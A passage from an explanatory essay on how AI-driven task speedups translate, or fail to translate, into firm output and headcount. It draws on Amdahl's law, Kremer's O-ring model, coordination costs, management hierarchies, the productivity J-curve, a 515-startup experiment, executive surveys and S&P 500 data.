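New products and new firms also take time to appear, so job losses may show up first. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden jump in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only about 0.25% and recover after about seven years. Job records up to early 2026 show no clear effect of AI in either direction, which is consistent with this gradual path but also with AI having no effect on employment.

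### Whether AI will do the new work too

This view assumes that extra output needs extra people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states that cheaper work leads to more jobs only if demand responds strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for labour. If AI resolves support queries more cheaply than people do, it can also resolve the extra queries that a lower price attracts, so even very elastic demand creates no support jobs.

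Partial replacement can have a similar effect if it goes far enough. At the firm with labour at 60% of costs and an elasticity of demand of 2, headcount peaks at 4% above the old level when each employee produces 50% more, and falls with any further gain in productivity. If each employee produced ten times as much, the firm would sell 4.7 times as many units with 53% fewer people. Its other costs, which would include its AI bill, prevent the price from falling by more than 60%, so past a certain point each productivity gain reduces the labour needed per unit without making the unit much cheaper.

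Defenders of the scale effect reply that automation has almost always been partial. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. As long as people still do part of a job, cheaper output can increase the demand for that part. Bessen argues that software still needs people to design new products and to check that the code does what the design requires.

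That reply is weaker now than when Bessen first made it. In 2019 it depended on AI being bad at many of the tasks people do, and Bessen limited the forecast to the next ten or twenty years because AI might later replace whole occupations. AI agents can now often complete a day's software work, including some of the checking. The growth in developer jobs shows that demand can outpace productivity gains of about 6% a year. For jobs to keep growing after a tenfold gain, demand would have to rise far more, and people would still have to do at least some of the added work.

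## The view that organisation limits the gains

Sceptics doubt that a firm turns faster tasks into more output, an assumption shared by those who predict growth without hiring and those who predict more hiring. Even if AI drafts a report in a minute, the meeting about it takes as long as before.

Most arguments for this view are decades older than generative AI. Some concern bottlenecks, and others concern coordination cost, the time and errors involved in getting separate people or systems to work together. Not all of them imply that firms will need more people, and a few suggest that AI could reduce the need for staff by more than a simple count of tasks would predict.

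### How slow steps hold back fast ones

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The rule now known as Amdahl's law applies to any sequence of steps. If a fraction p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a software team takes 100 days to deliver a new feature, and 30 of those go on writing code. The rest go on deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it. If AI makes coding 8 times faster, the 30 days shrink to 3.75 and the other 70 remain, so delivery takes 73.75 days and is 1.36 times faster. Even instant coding would leave 70 days, so delivery can never become more than 1.43 times faster. The table shows how many times faster the whole process becomes in this and other cases:

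| Share of the process that AI speeds up | 2 times faster | 8 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 4.71 | 10 |

Once AI does a step 8 times faster, further speed on that step adds little. Extending AI to more steps adds much more.

The same arithmetic applies to a motor factory described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026). One operator ran a machine that dips circuit boards, soldered the motor cables and inspected the finished motors, which took about 319 seconds per motor. A robot then took over the soldering. The researchers estimate that this cut the stage to between 160 and 176 seconds and raised its throughput by 81% to 99%. But a motor takes 3,197 seconds to make from start to finish, so throughput for the whole process rose by only about 5%. Even if the stage had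 taken no time, the gain would have been only 11%.

AI's effect on headcount depends on the share of staff hours it speeds up, which can differ from the share of delivery time. Suppose 40 of the software team's 100 days are spent waiting for a customer's approval, while the staff work on other projects. Coding takes half of the remaining 60 days, and AI cuts those 60 days to 33.75. Each feature still takes nearly 74 days to reach the customer, but the same staff can handle 78% more features. Time spent waiting therefore slows delivery without requiring more staff.

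Where the slow steps do use staff, the gain depends on whether people can move to them. Suppose that in a team of 100, 30 people code, 70 do everything else, and the two groups just keep pace. If the coders become 8 times faster, output does not rise at first, because the other 70 can handle no more than before and unreviewed code piles up. If the firm moves about 25 coders to the other work, output rises by about 36%, as Amdahl's law predicts. If the coders can't do that work, the firm has to hire about 25 people to get the same growth, while most of its coders have little to do.

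*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect a whole economy, has the same mechanism. The faster workers move to the tasks that AI can't yet do, the less those tasks hold back output. The model assumes that workers can move freely between tasks, which few firms could match in the short run, since a good programmer may be a poor negotiator.

### When one bad step spoils the product

Amdahl's law concerns speed and does not account for quality. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied processes in which a mistake at any step can ruin the result. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one kind of component, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer's other examples include slightly flawed garments that sell at half price and companies with excellent products that fail because of bad marketing.

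Kremer defines the quality of a step, q, as the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after a worker has done that step. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the step perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%. If the workers' mistakes are independent, the qualities multiply:

expected value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If each of ten steps preserves 99% of a product's value, about 90% remains at the end. If one of the ten preserves only 50%, about 46% remains. In Kremer's model, more labour can't make up for this loss, because he assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

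Combining the two models shows how doing some tasks much faster can add little to the value of a firm's output. Suppose the ten steps take equal time, and AI does three of them 8 times faster but at 90% quality instead of 99%. The same staff now produce 36% more items, but each item keeps only 68% of its full value on average, down from 90%, so total value rises by just 2%.

Because the success rates of the steps multiply, each step is also worth more when the others are reliable. In a ten-step process, improving one step from 90% to 99% adds 8 percentage points to the value of the product if the other nine are at 99%, but less than 4 points if they are at 90%. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who applied this idea to automation in 2015. He argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the people who do the other steps become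 more valuable. This gives a firm that uses AI a reason to keep good people at the remaining steps, though it doesn't settle how many.

Kremer also considers processes in which workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. A late mistake then wastes more work than an early one, so the most reliable workers should handle the last stages. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. By the same logic, a firm would use AI for first drafts and have its best people do the final checks. This may be why checking so often becomes the bottleneck.

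The O-ring model overstates the damage from mistakes that are easy to see and easy to fix. In the motor factory, the robot failed twice in 324 operations, and each failure took about 47 seconds to fix, which added about 0.5% to production time. Kremer's assumptions are more realistic for mistakes that are hard to spot, such as a wrong figure in a contract, which can go unnoticed for years.

### What workers do with the time AI frees

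In Kremer's model workers can't shift time between steps. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, let them do so. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the tasks that remain and does them better. The economist Alex Imas's newsletter goes through the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

Consider a worker who splits a 40-hour week evenly between two tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and output is one quality multiplied by the other. If AI takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did, the worker can spend all 40 hours on the other. Its quality doubles, and so does output. Output rises even if AI does its task worse than the worker did, as long as it is more than half as good. When AI takes over k tasks out of n, output rises if AI's quality, as a fraction of the worker's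 old quality, exceeds

(1 − k/n)^((n − k)/k).

For three tasks out of ten this is 0.44, so AI could be less than half as good as the worker and still raise output.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a contract rarely makes it twice as good. If AI matched the worker's quality on three of ten tasks, the model would predict twelve times the output, compared with at most 1.43 times under Amdahl's law. Kremer's definition caps quality at 100%, so a worker who already did the other seven tasks at 95% each could raise the product's value by at most 43%.

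The idea that people concentrate on the tasks that remain is more plausible than the size of the effect. If workers use the time they save to do better work rather than produce more units, the firm needs as many people per unit as before, and its revenue per employee rises only if customers pay more for the better product.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the tasks AI can do, overstate how many workers AI will displace. They also find that a firm may do best to automate several tasks at once, even if AI improves gradually. Imas's newsletter adds that a firm has more incentive to automate the last task in a job than the earlier ones. Suppose automating any one task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still needs people to do them, but if only that task remains, automating it can save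 the workers' entire wages. A reader replied that such jobs could become more and more valuable until firms suddenly no longer need anyone to do them.

Another reason the first few automated tasks may add little output is that workers learn on the job. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. An analyst who cleans the data by hand, for example, may notice errors that would otherwise spoil the conclusions. Workers therefore keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and output hardly rises. Automating the rest of the related tasks adds more output, because workers then have less reason to keep doing the earlier ones themselves.

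### The cost of working together

Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s and described the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His best-known conclusion is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A group of n people contains

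n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and fifty form 1,225.

Suppose each pair of team members needs half an hour a week to coordinate. In a team of ten, each person spends 4.5 hours of a 40-hour week on this, leaving 35.5 for other work. In a team of 41, each person spends 20 hours coordinating. Beyond that size, every new member takes up more of the others' time than he or she contributes, so the team's output falls.

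This makes it expensive to grow by hiring, but it also increases the benefit of needing fewer people. A team of 30 on these terms has 765 hours a week left for production. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, the team needs only 612 to do the same work. About 20 people can supply those hours, rather than the 24 that dividing 30 by 1.25 would give, because each person in a smaller team spends less time on coordination. Brooks's arithmetic therefore doesn't always support the sceptics, though it would if every AI agent also needed half an hour a week from each member of the team.

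Few large organisations let everyone coordinate with everyone else. They divide the work so that most people need to deal with only a few others, and the division itself has a cost. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, first published in 1992, describe the trade-off for a team of n specialists:

net output per member = B(H, n) − C(n).

B is what each member produces. It rises with team size n, because a larger team lets people specialise more, and with general knowledge H. C is the coordination cost per member. It also rises with n, because people in larger teams are more likely to misunderstand each other, shirk, or hold out for a larger share. The best size is where one more member adds as much to C as to B. Becker and Murphy argue that in modern economies coordination costs limit specialisation more often than the size of the market,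 the limit Adam Smith proposed. Most children's doctors, for instance, don't specialise in a single disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to visit several specialists to find out.

AI could change either side of this equation, with opposite effects on team size. Suppose B is $60,000 × √n a year and C is $5,000 × n. The best team has 36 members, each with a net output of $180,000. If AI halves the cost of coordination, C, the best team grows to 144 and net output per member doubles. But AI may instead give one person the knowledge of several specialists, so small teams lose less by not specialising. If B becomes $180,000 + $30,000 × √n and C stays at $5,000 × n, a team of 36 produces the same as before, but the best team now has nine members, each with a net output of $225,000.

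Becker and Murphy expected more knowledge to produce larger teams of narrower specialists, as it did in medicine and engineering. Whether AI has the same effect depends on whether it makes specialists better or less necessary. Their "team" can include people at several firms, such as a carmaker and its suppliers, so a smaller team does not always mean a smaller firm.

### Managers as the limit on a firm's size

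Other theories trace the limits on a firm to the people who run it. In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978), people differ in managerial talent, which determines who becomes a manager and how many employees and how much capital each manager controls. A better manager gets more out of every employee, but each additional employee adds less than the one before because a manager's attention is limited.

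A simplified example without capital shows what this implies for AI. If a manager of talent x with n employees produces x × n^0.8, and AI makes the manager 10% more effective while wages stay the same, the most profitable number of employees rises by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Output also rises by 61%, so the headcount elasticity is 1. Better management would therefore make firms larger, but their growth would depend just as much on hiring. Not every firm could grow like this at once, because competition for staff would push up wages.

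A firm in Lucas's theory has only one level of management. Rosen's *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (1982) extended the idea to a chain of command, in which a good decision at the top raises the productivity of everyone below. This multiplies the value of talent at the top and helps explain why the heads of large firms earn so much. An AI system that improved a chief executive's decisions could therefore be worth more than one that saved the executive's time.

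In 2000, Luis Garicano offered a different account of what managers do. In his account, production workers handle routine problems and pass the exceptions to someone who knows more. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain in their 2014 review of this work, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, that teaching everyone to solve rare problems would be wasteful, so a few experts learn and the others ask them. The experts' time is then the constraint. The review cites evidence from US law firms, where more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams.

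Suppose each worker meets 100 problems a week, solves 90 and passes ten to a manager, who spends half an hour on each. Every worker takes up five hours of the manager's week, so a manager with 35 hours for such questions has a span of control of seven. AI could change that number in several ways:

- If AI halves the number of exceptions and the rest take no longer than before, the span doubles to 14.
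- If AI solves only the easy exceptions, the span rises much less. Five easy ones at ten minutes each and five hard ones at 50 minutes also add up to five hours. Without the easy ones, each worker still needs more than four hours, and the span rises only to about eight.
- If AI doubles the number of problems each worker handles but the same share are exceptions, each worker needs ten hours of the manager's time, and the span falls to 3.5.

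When a firm gives AI to production workers but not to their managers, the managers become the bottleneck because their staff work faster. The firm may then need more managers per worker.

### What a flatter firm would save

If each manager supervises seven people, a firm with 2,401 production staff needs 343 first-line managers, 49 second-line managers, seven third-line managers and one person at the top. That makes 400 managers in four layers, or 14% of a total headcount of 2,801.

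In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Farach (2026) calculates the number of layers by dividing the logarithm of the number of workers by the logarithm of the span and rounding up. The number of managers is roughly the number of production staff divided by one less than the span. If the span doubles to 14, the firm needs about 185 managers, which saves about 215 people, or less than 8% of its headcount. Even removing every manager would cut headcount by only 14%. Managers usually earn more than the people they manage, so the percentage saving in wages is larger. If they earn twice as much on average, they account for a quarter of payroll, and halving their number saves about 13% of it.

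The number of layers may matter more than the number of managers. Oliver Williamson, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), argued that each layer distorts the instructions going down and the information coming up. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people in turn copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

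Williamson's measure is the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If the loss is the same at every layer and nothing corrects it, then α multiplied by itself once for each layer gives the share that reaches production staff. With 10% lost per layer, α is 0.9:

| Span of control | Management layers | Managers | Total headcount | Share of intentions that gets through |
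|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 400 | 2,801 | 66% |
| 14 | 3 | about 185 | about 2,586 | 73% |
| 49 | 2 | 50 | 2,451 | 81% |

Cutting the number of layers from four to two reduces headcount by 12.5%. It also raises the share of the production staff's work that serves the firm's aims from 66% to 81%, a 23% increase. If output rises by the same 23%, output per head rises by 41%, and better control contributes more to this gain than having fewer managers.

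But a manager with 49 people has much less time for each than a manager with seven. If the wider span raises the loss per layer from 10% to 19%, the share that gets through two layers falls back to 66% (0.81² ≈ 0.66). The wider span then improves control only if AI takes over enough of the manager's work to make up for the lost attention. Farach's model suggests a limit to this. If each employee raises some decisions that only a person can make, the manager's time for those decisions limits how many people they can manage.

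Nobody has measured a loss of 10% per layer across firms, and other economists have questioned how general the loss is. Calvo and Wellisz showed that monitoring limits a firm's size only if employees know when someone is watching them. If they can't tell, they have to work properly all the time, and extra layers do no harm. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* adds that direct ties between colleagues at the same level can reduce the loss, and that they help more when spans are wide. Staff in a firm with few managers could therefore make up for some of the missing supervision by coordinating with one another, though Brooks's arithmetic shows that this also takes time.

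The need for managers also limits what the firm can gain from AI in production. Suppose every production worker doubles output, so that about 1,200 people can do the work of 2,401. If they refer as many exceptions to managers as before, the firm still needs its 400 managers. Headcount falls from 2,801 to about 1,600, and output per head rises by 75% instead of 100%. Even if AI replaced all the production staff, the 400 managers would remain, and output per head could rise at most sevenfold.

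### Why costs can come before gains

Moving coders to other work, giving each manager more staff and removing layers of management all take time, and the staff who plan the changes produce less in the meantime. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. After a firm adopts a major new technology, its measured productivity dips, then rises above the old level, tracing a J on a graph.

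Part of the dip comes from how firms account for this work. Staff who redesign a process, clean up data or retrain colleagues are creating something of lasting value, but the firm records their wages as a cost and nothing as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while they do this, and too high later, when the firm benefits from an asset missing from its accounts.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees spends 10% of staff time on reorganising for two years, after which output per head is 20% above the old level. During those two years it needs 111 people to produce what 100 produced before, and from the third year only 83. If it keeps all 100 throughout, the extra output in the third year makes up for what it lost in the first two, and the firm comes out ahead only in the fourth. In a study of the first year alone, AI would appear to have made the firm less productive. Babina and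 colleagues found that growth at companies that invested in AI also took two to three years to appear.

Better AI can produce a similar pattern. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, in which a firm can hand AI an unbroken run of steps, or chain. In the model, the firm's gains don't rise steadily as AI improves, because small improvements may add little until they make it worthwhile to rearrange the steps.

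A firm with nothing to show for its AI spending can also use the J-curve as an excuse, since it can always say that the gains are still to come. The claim is more believable if the firm is visibly reorganising and has said when it expects results. A firm that has only bought AI subscriptions has not made the investment that, according to the theory, leads to later gains.

### Delays, caps and redesigned work

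Some of these limits only delay the gains, because a firm can retrain its coders, absorb the costs of reorganisation and teach its managers to run larger teams. The delay can still be long. The US telephone company AT&T began to replace its operators with automatic switches in the late 1910s, roughly thirty years after the switch was invented, and took until the 1970s to finish. The operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, so AT&T had to change those parts as well. For years, the switches also paid off only in larger markets.

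Other constraints limit the gains until the process changes. If a regulator requires a doctor to approve every prescription, a firm can't issue more prescriptions than its doctors can approve, even if AI speeds up the paperwork. Customers may insist on dealing with a person, or a decision may be so costly to reverse that nobody will leave it to AI. In these cases the firm has to hire as it grows, unless its staff have time to spare or the rule changes.

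Optimists reply that firms can redesign the process. Amdahl's cap of 1.43 holds only while the other 70% of the work stays as it is. Suppose code review takes 20 of the software team's 100 days, and the firm has people review only the riskiest quarter of changes. That saves 15 more days and makes delivery 1.70 times faster instead of 1.36. If the firm left review unchanged but AI also did half of the original 70 days of other work 8 times faster, delivery would be 2.3 times faster and the cap would rise to 2.9. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, notes that firms may adopt AI tools in packages and redesign the human work that remains.

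Demirer and colleagues show why the order of the steps matters in such a redesign. Suppose a job has six steps that each take a person ten minutes, and AI is better than people at the first, third and fifth. AI's work takes almost no time, but someone has to spend five minutes checking it whenever it passes to a person. If AI does only its three best steps, people spend 30 minutes on the other steps and 15 on checks, for a total of 45. If AI does the first five steps in a row, people spend ten minutes on the last step and five on a single check, for a total of 15. The second arrangement saves time as long as people spend less than 30 minutes repairing AI's weaker work on the second and fourth steps. A firm may therefore do best to give AI some steps that people do better, even though a task-by-task comparison would assign those steps to people.

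The existing data fit this part of the theory. Demirer and colleagues found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, and that firms use AI more where the steps suited to it are close together. But when AI carries out more steps in a row, people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. If AI is 99% reliable on each step, a chain of five steps preserves 95% of the product's value, and a chain of 50 preserves 61%. How far a firm can redesign work around a bottleneck therefore depends on how reliable AI is over many steps and how much an undetected error costs.

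## Whether faster tasks raise a firm's output

AI clearly speeds up many tasks. Sceptics disagree with the other two camps about how much of that gain reaches a firm's sales, and whether firms can increase that share by redesigning their work. A randomised experiment suggests that very small companies can, but the accounts of large companies show much less of an effect.

### An experiment with 515 startups

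In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether firms get more out of AI after seeing how others reorganised around it. They worked with 515 young companies in a three-month online accelerator, a programme that trains founders and introduces them to investors. The median team had four people, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. Just over half the companies already had customers, and about a third had revenue.

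Every startup received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools and three hours of technical training a week. In a weekly one-hour workshop, 260 randomly chosen startups studied ordinary startup methods, such as how to define an ideal customer, while the other 255 studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI. Buteau describes several of these companies in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. FazeShift, for example, collects money that customers owe to businesses. This process usually has eight steps, with clerks moving data by hand between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift automated every step and left people to handle only the exceptions. Gamma, which makes presentation software, reorganised so that one product manager could release features that used to need a team.

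Both groups had the same AI, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use it, which is only part of the value of having it. The startups that saw the examples differed from the rest as follows:

| Outcome | Difference from the other startups |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 against 6.1 (+44%) |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | +11 percentage points (+18%) |
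| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | −39.5% (about $220,000 less) |
| Demand for labour | no change |

Revenue rose far more than the number of tasks. The extra tasks were internal ones, such as building products and financial models, and founders did no more customer interviews or investor pitches than before. Better products might explain the difference, as might a few big successes, since the revenue gains were largest among the top 10% of startups. If the 255 startups would otherwise have earned $10,000 each on average, the best 13 could lift that average to $19,000 by earning an extra $177,000 each, even if the other 242 gained nothing. In *The Mapping Problem*, thinkingaides, a reader of the full paper, mentions a chart in which 46.6% of the startups that saw the examples had revenue, against 48.1% of the others. If that is right, the examples helped some startups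 earn more but did not increase the share that had any revenue.

With revenue this uneven and only about 250 startups in each group, the true effect could be well below or above 1.9. The plan that the researchers registered in September 2025, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), also listed revenue as only one of several secondary outcomes. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the company was still operating six months later. The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to look impressive by chance.

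Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. This is the same result in another form, since 26% compounded over the 2.7 additional uses gives about 1.9 times the revenue. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing AI use, but founders might also have picked up ideas about pricing or strategy from the examples.

### Why unchanged hiring plans prove little

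The near-doubling of revenue with no change in demand for labour does not show that the startups grew without hiring. The registered plan defines demand for labour as the kinds of skills that founders expected to advertise for, and demand for capital as the investment they expected to need, so neither measures actual hiring or investment. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, an article from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, nevertheless treats the results as proof that AI lets firms grow without a proportional increase in inputs.

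A startup of this size also would not usually hire because its sales had doubled. One successful startup in the Harvard article went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue, with four paying customers and no technical hires, but that would not pay an engineer for long, with or without AI. Startups at this stage mostly hire with investors' money, ahead of sales. Ten weeks is also too short to see whether a larger business later needs more people.

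The drop in the capital startups sought may be more informative. If the $220,000 drop was 39.5%, startups that saw the examples sought about $337,000 on average, and the others about $557,000. Salaries are usually a young company's largest cost, so founders who planned the same hires with much less money must have expected to cover more of the salaries from revenue, hire later, or spend less on other things.

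### How far startups resemble large firms

A four-person startup can change how it works over a weekend, but at a bank with 300,000 employees, old software, regulators and departments that depend on one another slow a redesign. This may be why the startups gained within ten weeks, while the J-curve described earlier can take years. A company with four customers can also double its sales without running short of buyers, whereas a large retailer would have to take business from rivals or persuade people to buy more. According to thinkingaides, Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their findings might not apply to established firms.

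The startups that did not see the examples may be a better guide to large firms. They had good tools, generous credits and expert training, which is more than most employees get, yet they found fewer uses for AI and earned less than the startups that did. This supports the sceptics' view that access to AI is not enough, but also the optimists' reply that firms can do something about it, with little effort if an hour of examples a week is enough.

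The researchers counted tasks but did not measure how well the startups did them. Thinkingaides points to one startup that replaced a part-time designer with AI and another that used AI to plan clinical trials. If nobody with the right expertise checks such a plan, one bad step could ruin the whole trial (the O-ring problem), and the failure could appear long after the ten weeks ended.

### What executives think AI has added

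*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, near the end of 2025. The executives estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and headcount that year and what change they expected in 2026. The implied gain in revenue per employee, calculated as the change in revenue minus the change in headcount, averaged 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026, with more than 2% expected in finance and in skilled services.

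Gains of this size would only slightly weaken the link between growth and hiring. If a firm grows by 5% and would normally add 5% more staff, it would need 4.4% more with a 0.6% gain (a headcount elasticity of 0.87) and 3.1% more with a 1.8% gain (an elasticity of 0.63).

The averages are also rough, because executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%. If one firm in five chose that band for revenue and the rest reported no change in revenue or headcount, the average revenue gain would be 0.6%. So a small average gain is compatible with the finding by Yotzov and colleagues that 89% of executives saw no effect on sales per employee.

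Executives gave higher figures when asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker. For 2025 they put it at about 1.7% in firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.1% in larger ones. Their expectations for 2026 were:

| Expected effect of AI in 2026 | Fewer than 500 employees | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +1.8% | +1.8% |
| Headcount | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| Revenue per employee, implied | +1.6% | +2.4% |
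| Output per worker, estimated directly | +3.0% | +3.1% |

Small and large firms expected AI to add the same percentage to revenue. For each 1% of revenue growth they attributed to AI, small firms expected headcount to rise by about 0.04%, while large firms expected it to fall by about 0.4%. These figures cover only the growth that executives credit to AI, so a small firm could still be hiring for other reasons. They are also forecasts, and large firms reported almost no effect on headcount in 2025. Scaled up to the whole economy, the 2026 forecasts come to about 500,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a margin of error from roughly 260,000 to 740,000.

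Executives expected the share of their workforce doing routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mostly because of cuts at large firms. They expected skilled technical roles to grow, more so at small firms. If they are right, many of the new jobs will be at different firms from those that cut clerical staff.

Baslandze and colleagues think executives perceive larger gains from AI than revenue shows because revenue takes time to respond and doesn't capture all improvements in quality. They note that the gains executives perceived in 2025 are close to those implied by their forecasts for 2026, as one would expect if revenue lags by about a year. But the same executives supplied both numbers, and an executive who is too optimistic about AI would overestimate both its current effect and the revenue that will follow. Some of the difference may also be time that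 AI saves but employees don't use to produce more.

Firms whose executives rated developing or improving products as a very important reason for investing in AI had larger implied gains in revenue per employee, by 0.8 percentage points in 2025 and 1.2 points in the 2026 forecast. The difference was nearly the same for reaching or serving customers. Production efficiency made a clear difference only in the 2026 forecast, and cutting labour costs made none in either year. This fits the view that AI helps firms grow through new products. However, these are correlations among some 360 firms, and the stated motives and industry together explain at most 13% of the variation.

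Cutting costs may help more than these figures suggest. Time saved in an accounts department, for example, raises revenue per employee only once the firm shrinks the department or moves its staff to work that brings in sales.

Most of the firms surveyed had not reorganised around AI. The median small firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026 and the median large firm $258, mainly on subscriptions, services and training. These firms resemble the startups that had tools and training but no examples of redesigned work, though the startups had far more AI to use.

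### What large companies' accounts show

If shallow use explains the small gains, companies that use AI more deeply should do better. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) looked for such companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US corporations. They had a language model score each company from 1 to 5 for each year, based on the paragraphs that mention AI in annual reports filed with the US financial regulator from 2016 to 2025. A score of 1 means no sign that the company uses AI. At 3, AI is part of some products or processes. At 4, the company uses AI regularly and expects financial results from it, and at 5, AI is central to the business. In 2025, 10% of companies scored 4 and 11% scored 5, up from a combined 5% in 2022.

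The researchers chose annual reports because companies face legal penalties for false statements in them, which should discourage hype. Industries that score highly also tend to have high rates of AI use in the Census Bureau's survey and in Ramp's payment records. Scores for individual companies can be odd. Apple scores 1 in every year, although it sells phones with AI features. The restaurant chain Chipotle scores 4 in 2018 and 1 from 2020 to 2024, which probably reflects what it chose to write about more than how it ran its restaurants. Errors like these tend to make a real effect harder to detect, so the study could miss a modest productivity gain.

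Yu and colleagues compared each company with itself in years when it scored 1, after allowing for changes that affected all companies in the same year. They estimated headcount and revenue per employee, and multiplying the two gives revenue:

| Companies and score | Headcount | Revenue per employee | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, 3 | +11% | −9% | +1% |
| Technology, 4 | +28% | −7% | +19% |
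| Technology, 5 | +44% | −7% | +34% |
| Other industries, 3 | −2% | −4% | −6% |
| Other industries, 5 | +22% | 0% | +22% |

No group shows a gain in revenue per employee. Technology companies that put AI at the centre of their business had 44% more staff (the paper uses logarithms, so it reports this as 36 percentage points) but 34% more revenue, a headcount elasticity of about 1.3.

But AI probably didn't cause most of the extra hiring. Yu and colleagues lean towards the explanation that large technology companies adopt AI earlier because they have the data, money and specialists. The study compares different years of the same company, so it may also pick up companies that were expanding anyway and happened to adopt AI. Many technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic. The estimates also combine ten years of data, most of it from before ChatGPT.

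Outside technology, companies had about 4% less revenue per employee in years when they scored 2 or 3 than in years when they scored 1. The cost and disruption of adoption could explain this, as the J-curve predicts, but so could weak sales, if struggling companies are more likely to try AI. The 6% fall in the revenue column fits weak sales better, because disruption from a new technology would not usually reduce sales that much. Companies that scored 5 had no less revenue per employee than before, and their profit margins were 12.6 percentage points higher, though that estimate comes from very few companies.

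Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, did find that AI investment raises productivity growth. They traced the gains to employees with AI skills whose jobs involve building knowledge specific to the firm, such as how to run its processes more efficiently. A company can praise AI at length in its annual report without employing anyone in such jobs, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

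### More code, but how much more software?

Each stage of software production leaves a record, which makes it easier to see where a gain gets lost. Developers save their work in batches called commits. They then open a pull request to have colleagues review a change before it is merged into the product. Customers receive the merged changes in a release.

The AI developer Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that each of its engineers was producing about eight times as much code as before. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's progress had sped up by much less, with its models improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI's help with research.

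Both figures can be right, because they apply to different stages. Writing code is one part of building a better model. Researchers also have to decide what to try, wait for computing power to run the experiments, and work out what the results mean. Under Amdahl's law, making one step 8 times faster doubles the speed of the whole process if that step used to take 57% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide here, because producing eight times as much code does not mean that coding takes an eighth of the time. Some of the code may be longer than it needs to be, and some may be for small tools nobody would have written by hand.

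Anthropic's figure is also per engineer, while METR's covers the whole company. A company that doubles its research staff and computing power may improve its models faster without any gain per person. METR thinks AI was the main cause, which reduces this concern, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that view. A doubling is still a large effect for an established company, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that bottlenecks cancel nearly all the gains from faster tasks. But the doubling is in research progress, and customers may not pay twice as much for models that improve twice as fast.

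Gains also shrink between stages at other companies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that developers using AI coding tools made smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits. Randomised trials in real workplaces have had mixed results even for merged pull requests. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, cites some that found no significant change and another that found a significant increase. In one small trial from 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

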